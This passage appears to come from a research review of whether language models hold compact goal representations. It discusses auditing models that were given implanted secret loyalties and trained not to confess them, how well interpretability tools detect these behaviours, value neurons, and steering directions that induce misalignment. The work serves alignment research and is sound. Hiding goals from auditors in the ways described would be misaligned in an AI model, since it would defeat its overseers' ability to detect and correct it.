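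With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on invented documents and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

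The investigator was part of the problem, because it sometimes left a tool unused or could not pick out the useful part of its output. More importantly for whether there is a goal component, an audit succeeded if the investigator named the behaviour. It could correctly name a secret loyalty without knowing which part of the model held it, and a list of active latents might describe only the loyalty's effects. The interpretability tools therefore helped some audits but did not pass even the location test.

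Researchers learn more when they can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that these differences revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text, in 33 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The paper considers this a flaw in using such models as stand-ins for real ones, because ordinary post-training combines many objectives and should leave weaker, more widely distributed traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly cautions that a tool's success on the implanted behaviours in auditing games may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Both objections apply most strongly to the findings of compact structure, since nearly all of them come from narrow fine-tuning.

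### Neurons that predict success

Reward signals are another place to look for an objective. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from the activity in a layer of a language model whether the model's eventual answer would be correct. The network learned much like the critic in an actor-critic agent, by making its estimate at each word consistent with its estimate at the next. It predicted about as well when they removed all but under 1% of the entries in that layer's activation vector, which they call value neurons.

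Setting the top 1% of these entries to zero in the second layer of a model with 7 billion parameters reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, and on another from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. Zeroing random entries in the same layer left the mathematics score at 77.0%. Zeroing the top entries in the fifth layer reduced mathematics accuracy even further, to 1.2%, but the comparison with factual recall was made only for the second layer.

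The model's ability to do the mathematics collapsed when the value neurons were removed, so they fail the removal test. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, and note that the neurons may matter because their activations are unusually large. Like the mouse's critic, these neurons might also hold an estimate that the model does not use to choose what to write. A direct test would be to make the neurons respond to wrong answers as they normally do to right ones, and check whether the model then worked competently towards wrong answers.

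### A compact disposition or a handle on something larger

On one reading, a language model has a compact setting for which character it is playing. This would explain why a few directions can make an aligned model misaligned, why bad medical advice and bad sports advice affect some of the same attention heads, and why holding out one small subspace during training prevented misalignment entirely. Post-training would select a setting, and narrow fine-tuning could change it. The setting would partly pass the location test, and it would pass the redirection test for any character the model has already learned.

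On the other reading, a steering direction influences structure that extends through much of the model. What an evil character says about a lost wallet depends on knowledge of wallets, owners and theft, and on habits of speech learned from many documents. Steering along the direction draws on all of this, much as a line in the prompt telling the model to be evil would. The direction need not contain the character's aims any more than that line does. This reading explains why dissimilar directions reduce sycophancy, why removing the persona subspace after training leaves most of the misalignment, and why capping has to be applied at many layers.

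The two readings are compatible if a model represents the choice of character compactly but not the character itself. The recurrent networks that learned 20 tasks worked in a similar way, with a few weights selecting the task and the rest of the network performing it. If language models are also arranged this way, persona vectors would be a poor way to give a model a new goal, because they could only select among characters the model had already learned in training.

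Most of these experiments also scored single replies. A model that recommends a crime in one answer has shown a disposition, but it has not had to plan, adapt to obstacles or return to its aim after an interruption. To test for a goal, researchers could give a steered model a multi-step task, choose an outcome absent from the persona's training examples, and measure whether the model still reaches that outcome after they change the circumstances.
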